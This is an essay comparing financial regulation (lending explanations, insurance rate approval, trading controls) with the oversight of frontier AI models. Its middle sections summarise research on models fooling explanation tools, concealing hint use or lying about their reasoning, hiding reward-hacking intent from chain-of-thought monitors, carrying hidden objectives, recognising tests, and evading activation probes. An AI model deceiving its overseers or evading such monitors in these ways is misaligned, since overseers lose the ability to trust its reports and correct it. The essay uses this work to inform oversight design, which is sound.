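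The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) counted 67 documents withdrawn that day. The bureau gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that weren't binding. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

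Lenders must still give reasons, because the circulars only interpreted the statute and Regulation B. Both still require specific reasons, and the official interpretation still requires accurate ones. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to the notices in the bureau's April 2026 rule. A lender that ticks the wrong box is therefore probably still breaking the law, but it has less reason to expect a federal agency to act. Consumers can still sue, and their lawyers can use the circulars' reasoning.

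The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners hasn't settled the matter. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the framework doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The complaint is slightly unfair because, as Morrison Foerster notes, the framework warns that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and it leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. But a bank mostly decides for itself how to respond to the warning.

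Colorado is going further. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Applicants with mistakes in their files may find the data more useful than four reason codes.

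### Two European rulings

In the European Union, the duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike a US notice, the explanation comes only if the person asks for it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled who owes the explanation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words quoted by the National Law Review, and rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. Otherwise neither company might have had to explain anything, because the agency could say it hadn't decided and the lender could say it didn't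 know how the score worked.

A bank that rents a language model might make the lender's half of that argument. But the ruling doesn't clearly make the model's developer answerable, because SCHUFA calculated a score for a named person, whereas a developer supplies a general tool and the bank writes the instructions.

The later case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good (blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (judgment, quoted by datenschutz-notizen).

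Handing over the algorithm wouldn't satisfy this requirement, since few customers could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. It would suit AI developers too, because their reasons for keeping details from the public are stronger than most companies' but don't obviously apply to a judge.

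### Dividing up a score with Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because a given answer earns the same number of points regardless of the applicant's other answers. In a machine-learning model, high card use might matter much more for someone with a small income than for someone with a large one, so there is no fixed number of points to subtract.

The score can still be divided among the inputs, and the most popular method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its members, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee built it into an explanation tool called SHAP. The tool starts from a baseline applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much the score changes each time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score from switching that input, taken over every possible order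 of switching.

In symbols, let *v*(*S*) be the change in the score after switching only the inputs in the set *S*. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is the sum, over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, of

|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)].

Suppose low income alone would lower an applicant's score by 20 points, high card use alone by 30, and both together by 80. The two factors can be added in only two orders, so only those two need averaging.

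| Order of switching | Points lost to income | Points lost to card use |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then card use | 20 | 60 |
| Card use, then income | 50 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 45 |

The values add up to the full 80. The inputs do 30 points more damage together than separately, and the method splits those 30 equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model shows that it is correct.

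The convention can mislead an applicant. Say the baseline applicant clears the pass mark by 40 points, so this applicant misses it by 40. With the baseline income, she would lose only the 30 points for card use and pass by 10. But a value of 35 for income suggests that she would still fall 5 points short. To tell her how to get approved, the lender should rerun the model with a different income, which is close to what the European court suggested.

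Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline. For a plain scorecard, they equal the shortfalls in the first table, where changing the baseline moved payment history from third place to first.

Correlated inputs make it harder to identify the main reason for a decision. Suppose a lender's data include salary and monthly bank deposits, which rise and fall together. One model takes off 40 points for a low salary and doesn't use deposits, while another takes off 20 for a low salary and 20 for low deposits. The two models give almost every real applicant the same score. But if an applicant with a low salary and low deposits also loses 30 points for card use, her top reason is salary under the first model and card use under the second.

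The software also needs a rule for inputs it hasn't switched yet. Some versions always use the baseline's values, which means scoring unlikely applicants, such as someone with a large salary and no deposits. Others fill in values that are realistic given the known inputs. Low deposits then imply a low salary, so deposits get half of the 40 points even in the model that doesn't use them. A notice based on that result would give the applicant deposits as a reason, though the lender never scored them, which the CFPB's interpretation forbids.

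### How well explanation tools work when the lender is honest

A validator at an honest bank wants to know whether an explanation tool names the inputs that drive the model. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, studied this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They used tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools such as SHAP, to explain the same credit models. One check was whether changing the inputs a tool had named moved the predicted risk more than changing randomly chosen inputs did.

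Some tools did well on this check, including on complex models. But they often disagreed with each other about the same applicant, and none was best at everything. A bank can reasonably use such a tool if its validators run a similar check on the bank's own model. It can't just buy a well-known product and assume the reasons are right, which is roughly what the CFPB warned about in its 2022 footnote.

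The check still takes a lot for granted. The researchers knew which model they were explaining, and nobody had built it to fool them.

### Catching a lender that hides something

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built models to fool explanation tools. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by feeding the model many altered versions of one applicant's data and measuring how the output changes. Many of these altered versions look unlike any real person, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their combined system applied a discriminatory rule to real applicants and switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector classified an input as coming from an explanation tool.

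In a test on German credit data, a rule decided purely by sex, but the explanation tools LIME and SHAP could both be led to attribute its decisions to an innocuous input. LIME was easier to fool. A frontier model that recognises a test poses the same problem, except that in the credit test somebody built the behaviour in deliberately.

An examiner with the lender's files wouldn't be fooled by this trick. The system discriminates against real applicants, so comparing approval rates for men and women would show a very large gap. The examiner could also insist on running the deployed code rather than accepting the lender's explanations. The trick works only on someone who sees nothing but the explanations, which is roughly the public's position.

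In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a regulator should look at when it can process only limited information about a complex model. They analyze this mathematically, assuming that the lender and the regulator want somewhat different things. They find that allowing only models simple enough for the regulator to understand completely is wasteful, unless the two sides' interests are far apart or complex models hardly predict better than simple ones.

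If the regulator allows complex models, a general-purpose explanation is a poor way to oversee them. It describes what drives the model's predictions on average, and the regulator's concern may be only a small part of that. For example, an applicant's college might account for 2% of the variation in scores but most of the gap between Black and white applicants. A list of the five most important inputs would leave out the college. The regulator does better to ask directly what produces the gap. In the paper's tests on real lending data, complex models overseen with targeted tools did better than simple ones for both the lender and the regulator.

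I find this the most useful result of the lot for AI oversight, because it tells the regulator to begin with the harm.

The same advice applies when a developer gives a supervisor a general account of how its model works. The supervisor should ask what makes the model help with a cyberattack, for example, or conceal a mistake.

### When the model writes its own reasons

Unlike scorecards, language models can explain a decision in plain English, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. A bank could ask one to assess a loan application and paste its reasons into the notice. But the law requires the notice to state the factors that actually produced the decision, and the written reasoning often leaves them out.

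Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) found that models sometimes denied using a hint even when the instructions told them they could use it and asked about anything unusual in the question.

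In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants, a task closer to lending than answering quiz questions with hints. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates for otherwise equivalent candidates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part, so neither an applicant who received it nor an examiner who read many examples would have learned of the bias.

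Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but it can't easily plan complicated sabotage without writing some of the plan down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding such reasoning without substantial help (*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025).

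OpenAI researchers put this to practical use in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), using one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

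So a confession in the reasoning is strong evidence, but a supervisor can infer little from its absence. A supervisor would also need to know whether the developer had trained the reasoning to look good, because that can destroy its value as evidence. The change log should record any such training.

A bank can avoid relying on the model's explanation of its decision by changing one fact in the application and resubmitting it, as in the tests for racial bias. It has to run each version many times because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model approves an application in 30% of runs and, with a higher income, in 40%. With 50 runs of each version, the difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 400 runs of each, it is about three standard errors. Running that many takes little computation for one disputed refusal, but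 much more for every possible input on every application.

Better still, the bank can keep the language model out of the final decision. The model could fill in a form from payslips and bank statements, and an ordinary scorecard could then score the form. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender whose system has several parts must take its reasons from the part the applicant failed, which here would be the scorecard. The language model might still misread a payslip, but an applicant who can see the data, as in Colorado, could spot the error.

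### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, without relying on the text it produces. This suits auditing well in principle and has helped with a few audits, but it hasn't yet replaced ordinary testing.

The best-known trial is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025). Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. The trial is good evidence for giving auditors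 deep access, but weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found weaker support for interpretability tools. It used 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models did not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated a wide variety of questions for the model. Some tools that performed well when tested alone didn't help the agent at all.

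Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in 2025. Its sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method that looks for a single direction in the model's internal activity.

Interpretability has contributed most where testers already had a specific suspicion. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic worried that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals of that recognition, misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests. Reading the model's answers would not have shown this. Karvonen and Marks likewise looked for the internal signals for race and sex, and removing them usually brought the gap in interview rates below 1%. Both cases fit the advice of Blattner, Nelson and Spiess to focus the tool on the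 specific harm.

These tools can also be fooled. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey et al. (2024) altered a model's inputs so that it still produced harmful answers while its internal activity looked harmless. In some tests, the share of harmful cases that a probe caught fell from 100% to zero. An auditor should therefore run interpretability tools on the deployed model, choose the tools without telling the developer in advance, and treat an alarming result as a lead, to be confirmed by changing the model or its input and observing its behavior.

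## Approving insurance prices before they are used

Insurers in many US states have to justify their prices before using them, whereas lenders explain a refusal after making it. The insurer sends its pricing formula and the statistics behind it to a state regulator, who can object before any customer pays. Little else in financial regulation is as close to licensing an AI model before release.

State laws typically require that rates not be "inadequate, excessive, or unfairly discriminatory". An inadequate rate is too low to cover claims, which could eventually bankrupt the insurer. "Unfairly discriminatory" is narrower than "discrimination" in lending. Insurance regulators mostly use it to mean charging different prices to customers with the same expected costs. They can therefore approve a factor that makes insurance more expensive for one racial group if it predicts claims, unless the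 state bans that factor.

Whether the insurer has to wait for an answer depends on the state and the type of insurance.

| System | When the insurer can charge a new rate |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | Once the regulator approves it or, in some states, once a deadline passes without an objection |
| File and use | After filing it, sometimes with a short wait |
| Use and file | Immediately, if it files soon afterwards |
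| Flex rating | Without approval, if the change stays within a set band |
| No file | Immediately, with no routine filing |

The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of their chief insurance regulators. The NAIC writes common guidance and lends states its technical staff, but it has no power over insurers.

### One filing from submission to decision

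Suppose a home insurer in a prior-approval state wants to raise its prices and introduce a new pricing model. It submits its proposal through SERFF, the states' shared electronic filing system.

The insurer first has to justify the average increase. Suppose its current prices bring in $100 million a year and recent claims cost $66 million a year. If it expects claim costs to grow by 3% a year over the three years until the new policies are in force, they will reach about $72 million, and fixed costs add $8 million. Commissions, taxes and profit take 25% of every premium, so the insurer needs $80 million ÷ 0.75, or about $107 million, a 7% increase. If it instead assumes that claim costs will grow by 7% a year, it can use the same records to justify an increase of about 18%.

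Gennady Stolyarov, who represents Nevada on the NAIC's actuarial task force, used those two growth rates as an example in May 2026, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026). He argued that an insurer can pick the higher figure without breaking any actuarial standard, so a reviewer has to ask why the insurer chose it.

Most models behind home and car insurance prices are generalised linear models, according to the NAIC's review manual (2025). Typically, the base price is multiplied by a factor for each characteristic of the customer or their home. If the base price is $1,000 and the factors are 1.20 for an old roof, 0.90 for brick walls and 0.95 for an alarm, the customer pays $1,026. The model adds up a coefficient for each characteristic to get the logarithm of the expected cost, so a coefficient of 0.182 for an old roof becomes a factor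 of *e*^0.182, or 1.20. It estimates all the coefficients together, so it doesn't count the same risk twice when old roofs are more common on wooden houses.

The NAIC's guidance sorts the information a reviewer might want into four levels. Level 1, which a reviewer needs to begin, covers the data sources, the type of model, a definition of every variable and the results of statistical tests. Level 2 includes the full formula, with every coefficient needed to calculate the result for any real or hypothetical customer. Reviewers ask for Levels 3 and 4 only if they still have concerns. The NAIC expects insurers to have more than half of the information in the four levels on file already.

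Reviewers check whether state law allows each variable and whether chance could explain its apparent link to claims. The guidance tells them to question a p-value above 5%. At Level 3, they can also ask for a rational explanation of the link. For example, an insurer that uses murder or theft statistics to predict wind damage should explain why, though it needn't prove that one causes the other.

One of the most revealing Level 4 items is the list of variables the insurer tried and dropped. An insurer that tests 1,000 independent variables that predict nothing has a 63% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.001. That variable will look like a strong predictor if the filing leaves out the other 999.

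The reviewer then sends written objections, perhaps asking the insurer to defend its 7% growth rate. The insurer answers with more evidence or a lower figure. This may take several rounds before the state approves or rejects the filing or the insurer withdraws it. Some states have only about 30 days to respond.

Stolyarov said that Nevada's reviewers had cut proposed price increases and estimated substantial savings for consumers. Some large insurers had initially asked for bigger increases in Nevada than in California, even though their Nevada business was already very profitable and the most destructive wildfire in the state's history affected just 29 homes. This is decent evidence that review can catch a bad assumption, but the regulator estimated the savings itself, and a smaller increase saves consumers money whether or not the original request was justified.

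### Lending reviewers to the states

Many state insurance departments have no actuary on staff. In spring 2026 the NAIC task force ran basic training on rate filings for regulators who had passed few or no actuarial exams, and more than 140 people attended. The organisers did not plan to extend the training to predictive models.

States can instead ask the NAIC's model reviewers for help, at no charge. The regulator first checks a shared database to see whether another state has already had the model reviewed. If none has, the NAIC responds to the request within two business days with a date for its report. It also reserves two later slots to review the insurer's answers to objections, and aims to finish each review within 30 days. Two 30-day rounds would take 60 days, not counting the first review or the time the insurer takes to respond.

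Because the team is small, it mostly reviews models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors operating in at least ten states, and it limits each state to two new models a month. It neither approves models nor recommends approval, as the NAIC (2025) reminded insurers that autumn. It also doesn't check for disparate impact, so an insurer can't cite its review as evidence that a model is fair to different racial groups.

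The NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025) includes insurers' comments on the manual. A trade association for mutual insurers wrote that the NAIC's reviews were generally slower than the states' own. Allstate asked the NAIC to tell companies when it was reviewing their models and to show them the reports, which only regulators can see. The request seems reasonable, since an insurer that never reads the criticism may repeat the same mistake in the next state.

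The method also works less well on newer models. Norman Niami of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association pointed out that some models combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees, so they have no single factor for an old roof. An insurer could file every tree, but he doubted anyone would learn much from them. It could not file a table of every possible result either, because just 20 characteristics with five values each make about 95 trillion combinations. Niami represents insurers, who would like to file less, but he is right that a complete description of a model can be useless to a reviewer.

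### Charging loyal customers more

Price optimisation means setting prices partly by how customers are likely to respond to them. An insurer that expects a customer to renew without shopping around can charge that customer more than the risk justifies.

In 2013 Allstate told Maryland's regulator that nearly all of its roughly 93,000 Maryland car insurance customers were paying prices that no longer matched their risk. It proposed to adjust their prices with a model that considered how likely they were to leave. Journalists at The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed the filing in 2020 and found that the model would have cut overcharged customers' prices by no more than half a percent. Increases could have been up to 20% for customers who already paid the most and up to 5% for everyone else.

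Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory and told insurers in 2014 to stop using price optimisation. More than a dozen states took similar positions. The journalists could analyse the filing seven years later only because it was a public record with enough detail to test. Bank examinations rarely produce a public record that detailed.

According to minutes from the NAIC, its white paper on price optimisation adopted the principle that customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same cover. That principle is hard to apply to a filing. For example, the data might support multiplying the premium for a home with an old roof by anything from 1.15 to 1.25, and an insurer could choose 1.25 because people with old roofs seldom switch. The same minutes record a complaint that regulators had to review filings one at a time, variable by variable, with no agreed standard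 for what was acceptable.

Since January 2022, the UK has instead barred home and car insurers from setting a renewal price higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had found that insurers were raising prices year after year for customers who stayed, a practice known as price walking. About six million people were overpaying by a total of £1.2 billion a year, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*.

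To enforce this, the FCA can compare two quotes from the same firm without understanding the model that produced them, whether it is a short table or a neural network. The difficult part is deciding which new customer counts as equivalent.

Three years later, FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Paper 25/2* that existing home insurance customers had paid an average of £95 more than new ones before the ban and £49 more after it. The FCA doesn't think the remaining gap shows widespread price walking. When its supervisors investigated individual firms, they generally found either technical errors or an acceptable explanation.

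In car insurance, new customers went from paying £21 more than existing ones to paying £109 more. The FCA counts this as a success because customers who renew are lower risks and should pay less. That is plausible, but the gap could also have grown because new customers became riskier or more expensive to insure.

The better evidence comes from a comparison that tries to hold inflation and other influences constant. From it, economists estimated that the ban and its accompanying rules lowered car insurance prices by £6.63 per policy, worth about £1.6 billion over ten years. The ten-year figure is highly uncertain, with a range from £163 million to £3 billion, and the FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. The FCA had also predicted £1.7 billion of savings in home insurance, but the economists found no statistically significant effect on prices there. Firms that volunteered figures reported higher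 running costs than the FCA had expected, £1.2 million against £0.7 million for large firms.

On balance, the ban seems to have reduced price walking and saved drivers a little money. According to CFOtech UK, some in the industry would prefer Ireland's version, which lets insurers compete freely for new customers and restricts price walking after that.

### Colorado, New York and the NAIC's AI questionnaire

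US regulators have also begun to ask about insurers' algorithms outside rate filings. Colorado's 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). Such data might include credit scores, shopping habits or court records. According to the Colorado General Assembly's (2021) cost estimate, the law required the insurance commissioner to write testing rules for each type of insurance, including how insurers must remedy problems.

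Colorado's insurance commissioner began by regulating how insurers govern their models. A 2023 regulation required life insurers to report on their compliance in June 2024 and attest to it every year from that December (JD Supra, 2023). In August 2025 the state extended the regulation to car and health insurers, who have had to produce evidence of compliance on request since July 2026 (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation*, 2025). Insurers need written principles for how they design, use and monitor their models, and their directors and executives share responsibility for the results.

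Colorado has taken much longer to settle how insurers should test for bias. A 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race, much as fair lending testers do, and investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points or premiums by at least 5%. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reports that in September 2025, four years after the law passed, insurers were still waiting for the state's guidance on quantitative testing. By then, Colorado could ask an insurer who was responsible for checking a model for bias, but it had not set a limit on how much bias was acceptable.

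New York's financial regulator went further on testing methods in a July 2024 circular on AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. It expects insurers to assess their own models using the three steps of a disparate impact case, including the search for a less discriminatory alternative. It suggests several statistical measures but doesn't set a passing score.

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that asks insurers to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems, and roughly half the states have since issued versions of it. The NAIC then drafted four questionnaires, together called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners find out what insurers do in practice. NAIC (2026) suggests that examiners can start by asking how much AI a company uses and then move on to more detailed questions.

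Twelve states began a trial of the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues' *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Most chose between one and ten insurers each. Examiners don't have to use the tool, Iowa's commissioner said in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025), and under a proposed wording, the tool's questions on governance and risk were not meant to create new requirements (NAIC (2026)). Surveys of the companies were due to run until 30 September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The trial should show whether insurers can answer the questions. To learn whether the answers help find harmful models, regulators would have to compare them with what examiners later discover.

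### Delay and prices below cost

Approval in advance is most valuable when a mistake is hard to undo. A state can order refunds for an excessive rate, but it can't easily compensate people who went without insurance because of the price. Maryland stopped Allstate's plan before it cost anyone money. An insurer is also more likely to answer awkward questions quickly if it can't charge the new price until it has answered them.

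But waiting for approval costs insurers money when their expenses are rising. The Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025) reports that home insurance filings took substantially longer to approve in 2024 than in 2010, and that the gap between the increases insurers requested and those they received widened. The council, which insurers support, argues that these changes weakened insurers' financial results. The wider gap could equally mean that insurers had started asking for too much.

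Niami told the NAIC task force that average increases in 2023 were about 1% lower in prior-approval states than in use-and-file states. This small difference could mean that customers saved money or that prices were held below cost. Regulators have a reason to err towards low prices, because voters notice a price rise immediately. Prices that stay too low can make a regulator look successful while insurance becomes harder to buy, because insurers stop accepting new customers or leave the state, and people turn to an insurer of last resort.

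A working paper by researchers at Harvard Business School and the Federal Reserve found that strict rate regulation in one state can also raise rates in others. After losses, insurers changed their rates less often and by less in strictly regulated states, and they made up for it by raising rates in less regulated states. The NAIC's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper, concludes that states design and review rates to reflect the expected cost in each state.

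These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the NAIC describes the purpose of the review process, while the researchers studied the resulting prices. Stolyarov's growth rates show how every filing could comply with the rules while some customers still paid for disasters elsewhere. He called for a study covering several states and a longer period, which would be more persuasive than another account of the rules.

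Approval can also protect the company from lawsuits. Under the filed-rate doctrine, courts in many states won't hear a claim that an approved rate was unreasonable. If AI developers got similar protection, a rushed approval could leave people injured by a model unable to sue its developer.

### Approving a frontier model

A rate filing describes a fixed formula for one product, so the reviewer can calculate what any homeowner would pay and how much depends on a doubtful assumption. No filing could do the same for a frontier model, even if it included every weight, for much the same reason Niami gave about decision trees.

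The lack of a pass mark is a worse problem. "Excessive" is vague, but actuaries can quantify it using claims records. Without such records, officials judging frontier models might approve nearly everything for fear of holding back an important industry, or delay nearly everything for fear of blame, and the public would learn little about the models either way.

A requirement for approval before release, like the one in the US Senate's MONITOR Act, can also take effect too late to address some of the most serious risks. An insurance rate has no effect until customers pay it, but an AI agent can do damage inside the company developing it before release. Regulators would need to see the filing before the company gives the model broad access to its internal systems.

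Models also change faster than insurance prices. If a developer produces a significant new version every two months, and each review has two rounds of objections at the NAIC's target pace, the decision on each version would come at roughly the time the next one is ready. Developers might combine changes into fewer, larger releases, which would be harder to review, or postpone safety fixes to avoid a new filing.

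File and use suits these conditions better than prior approval. The developer would send a standard filing before it first used a new model internally, wait a short time and go ahead unless the regulator objected. The regulator could reserve longer reviews for material changes, such as a large gain in dangerous abilities, giving the model permission to change training code or removing a safeguard. The developer would record routine updates in the change log. For this to work, the regulator would need the authority to stop a model already in use.

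The four levels would also transfer well. Level 1 could cover what the model is, where it will run, which safeguards it has and how it performed in tests. The regulator would ask for more only if the answers raised concerns, so a small team would not be overwhelmed with documents. Instead of a list of dropped variables, the developer would submit a list of every safety test it ran, including those it abandoned or left out of its public report. A developer that ran 30 tests and described only the best 20 would give a misleading impression even if everything it reported were true.

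The British approach is useful where regulators can name two outcomes that ought to match. For example, they could require an AI shopping assistant to give the same recommendation whether or not its operator earns a commission on the product. Anyone with access to the assistant could test that by changing that one fact, regardless of how the model works. Regulators would find it much harder to name such a pair for a model's willingness to help with a biological weapon.

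Sharing reviewers may work better for AI than it does for insurance. State insurance departments oversee thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers build frontier models. One expert team could therefore review every major model and share its reports with regulators in several states or countries. Each regulator would still make its own decision, as the states do in insurance. The team should also show its report to the developer, so the company can correct factual errors and fix the problems before its next filing.

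## Limiting and stopping trading algorithms while they run

A regulator who lets a company use a model before the review is finished needs a way to limit the damage if the model turns out to be bad. Trading firms and stock exchanges have worked on this problem for years, because a trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before a person has looked at the first one. They therefore check the orders as well as the algorithm, and most of the checks are automatic.

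The main US rule is the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. The EU's counterpart is RTS 6, a more detailed technical standard from 2016, which the UK kept after leaving the EU.

### From the test server to the audit trail

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires a firm to test a new algorithm on systems separate from its trading systems. The tests should show that the algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in a stressed market. A designated person then authorises the launch. Before launch, the firm also limits how many securities the algorithm can trade, how many exchanges it can use, and how large its orders and positions can be. The firm must record every material change to its trading software,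 including the date and who made and approved it.

Testing is the only one of these steps meant to assess the algorithm itself. The controls used after launch mostly monitor its behavior.

Before an order leaves the firm, software compares it with limits that a trader can't override. If a share trades at $50 and the firm allows prices within 5% of that, the software blocks an order to buy at $60. Other limits cap the value of an order, the number of shares and the number of messages sent to the exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also requires US brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that look like duplicates or would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. RTS 6 adds a throttle, which switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee switches it back on.

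Many hedge funds reach the exchange through a broker, and a fund in a hurry might prefer no checks at all. The US rule therefore puts the financial limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" and requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. RTS 6 similarly requires a client's orders to pass through the access provider's own checks, whatever checks the client runs.

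RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and someone independent of that trader to monitor it while it trades. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm also compares its own trading records with those of exchanges and brokers, because a malfunctioning system may record its trades incorrectly.

If something goes wrong, the firm needs a kill switch that immediately cancels its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects the firm to be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades.

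Exchanges have their own controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to manage volatility, run their own checks on orders, and have policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling trades. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all stock trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 13% does the same, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual stock also pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average.

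Trading halts have a mixed record. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in the main stock index futures contract seems to have stopped the fall there, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days. Its thresholds were only 5% and 7%, and traders appear to have rushed to sell before trading stopped.

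The last control is a record that lets investigators reconstruct events. After the flash crash, US regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full account, partly because the records were scattered. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order from the broker that received it to its execution or cancellation. The database took more than a decade to finish, and the industry has fought over who should pay for it.

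### Knight Capital's forgotten server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still had code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

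Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received some of 212 small customer orders and kept trading on them long after they had been filled. Staff couldn't find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

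Knight had several of the right controls, but they weren't connected. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, and nothing stopped new orders when the account passed it. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen that sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged on busy days. Knight also had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

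Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second. Even without detecting the old code, a connected limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders within the first second, and one 100 times higher would have stopped them in under a minute and a half.

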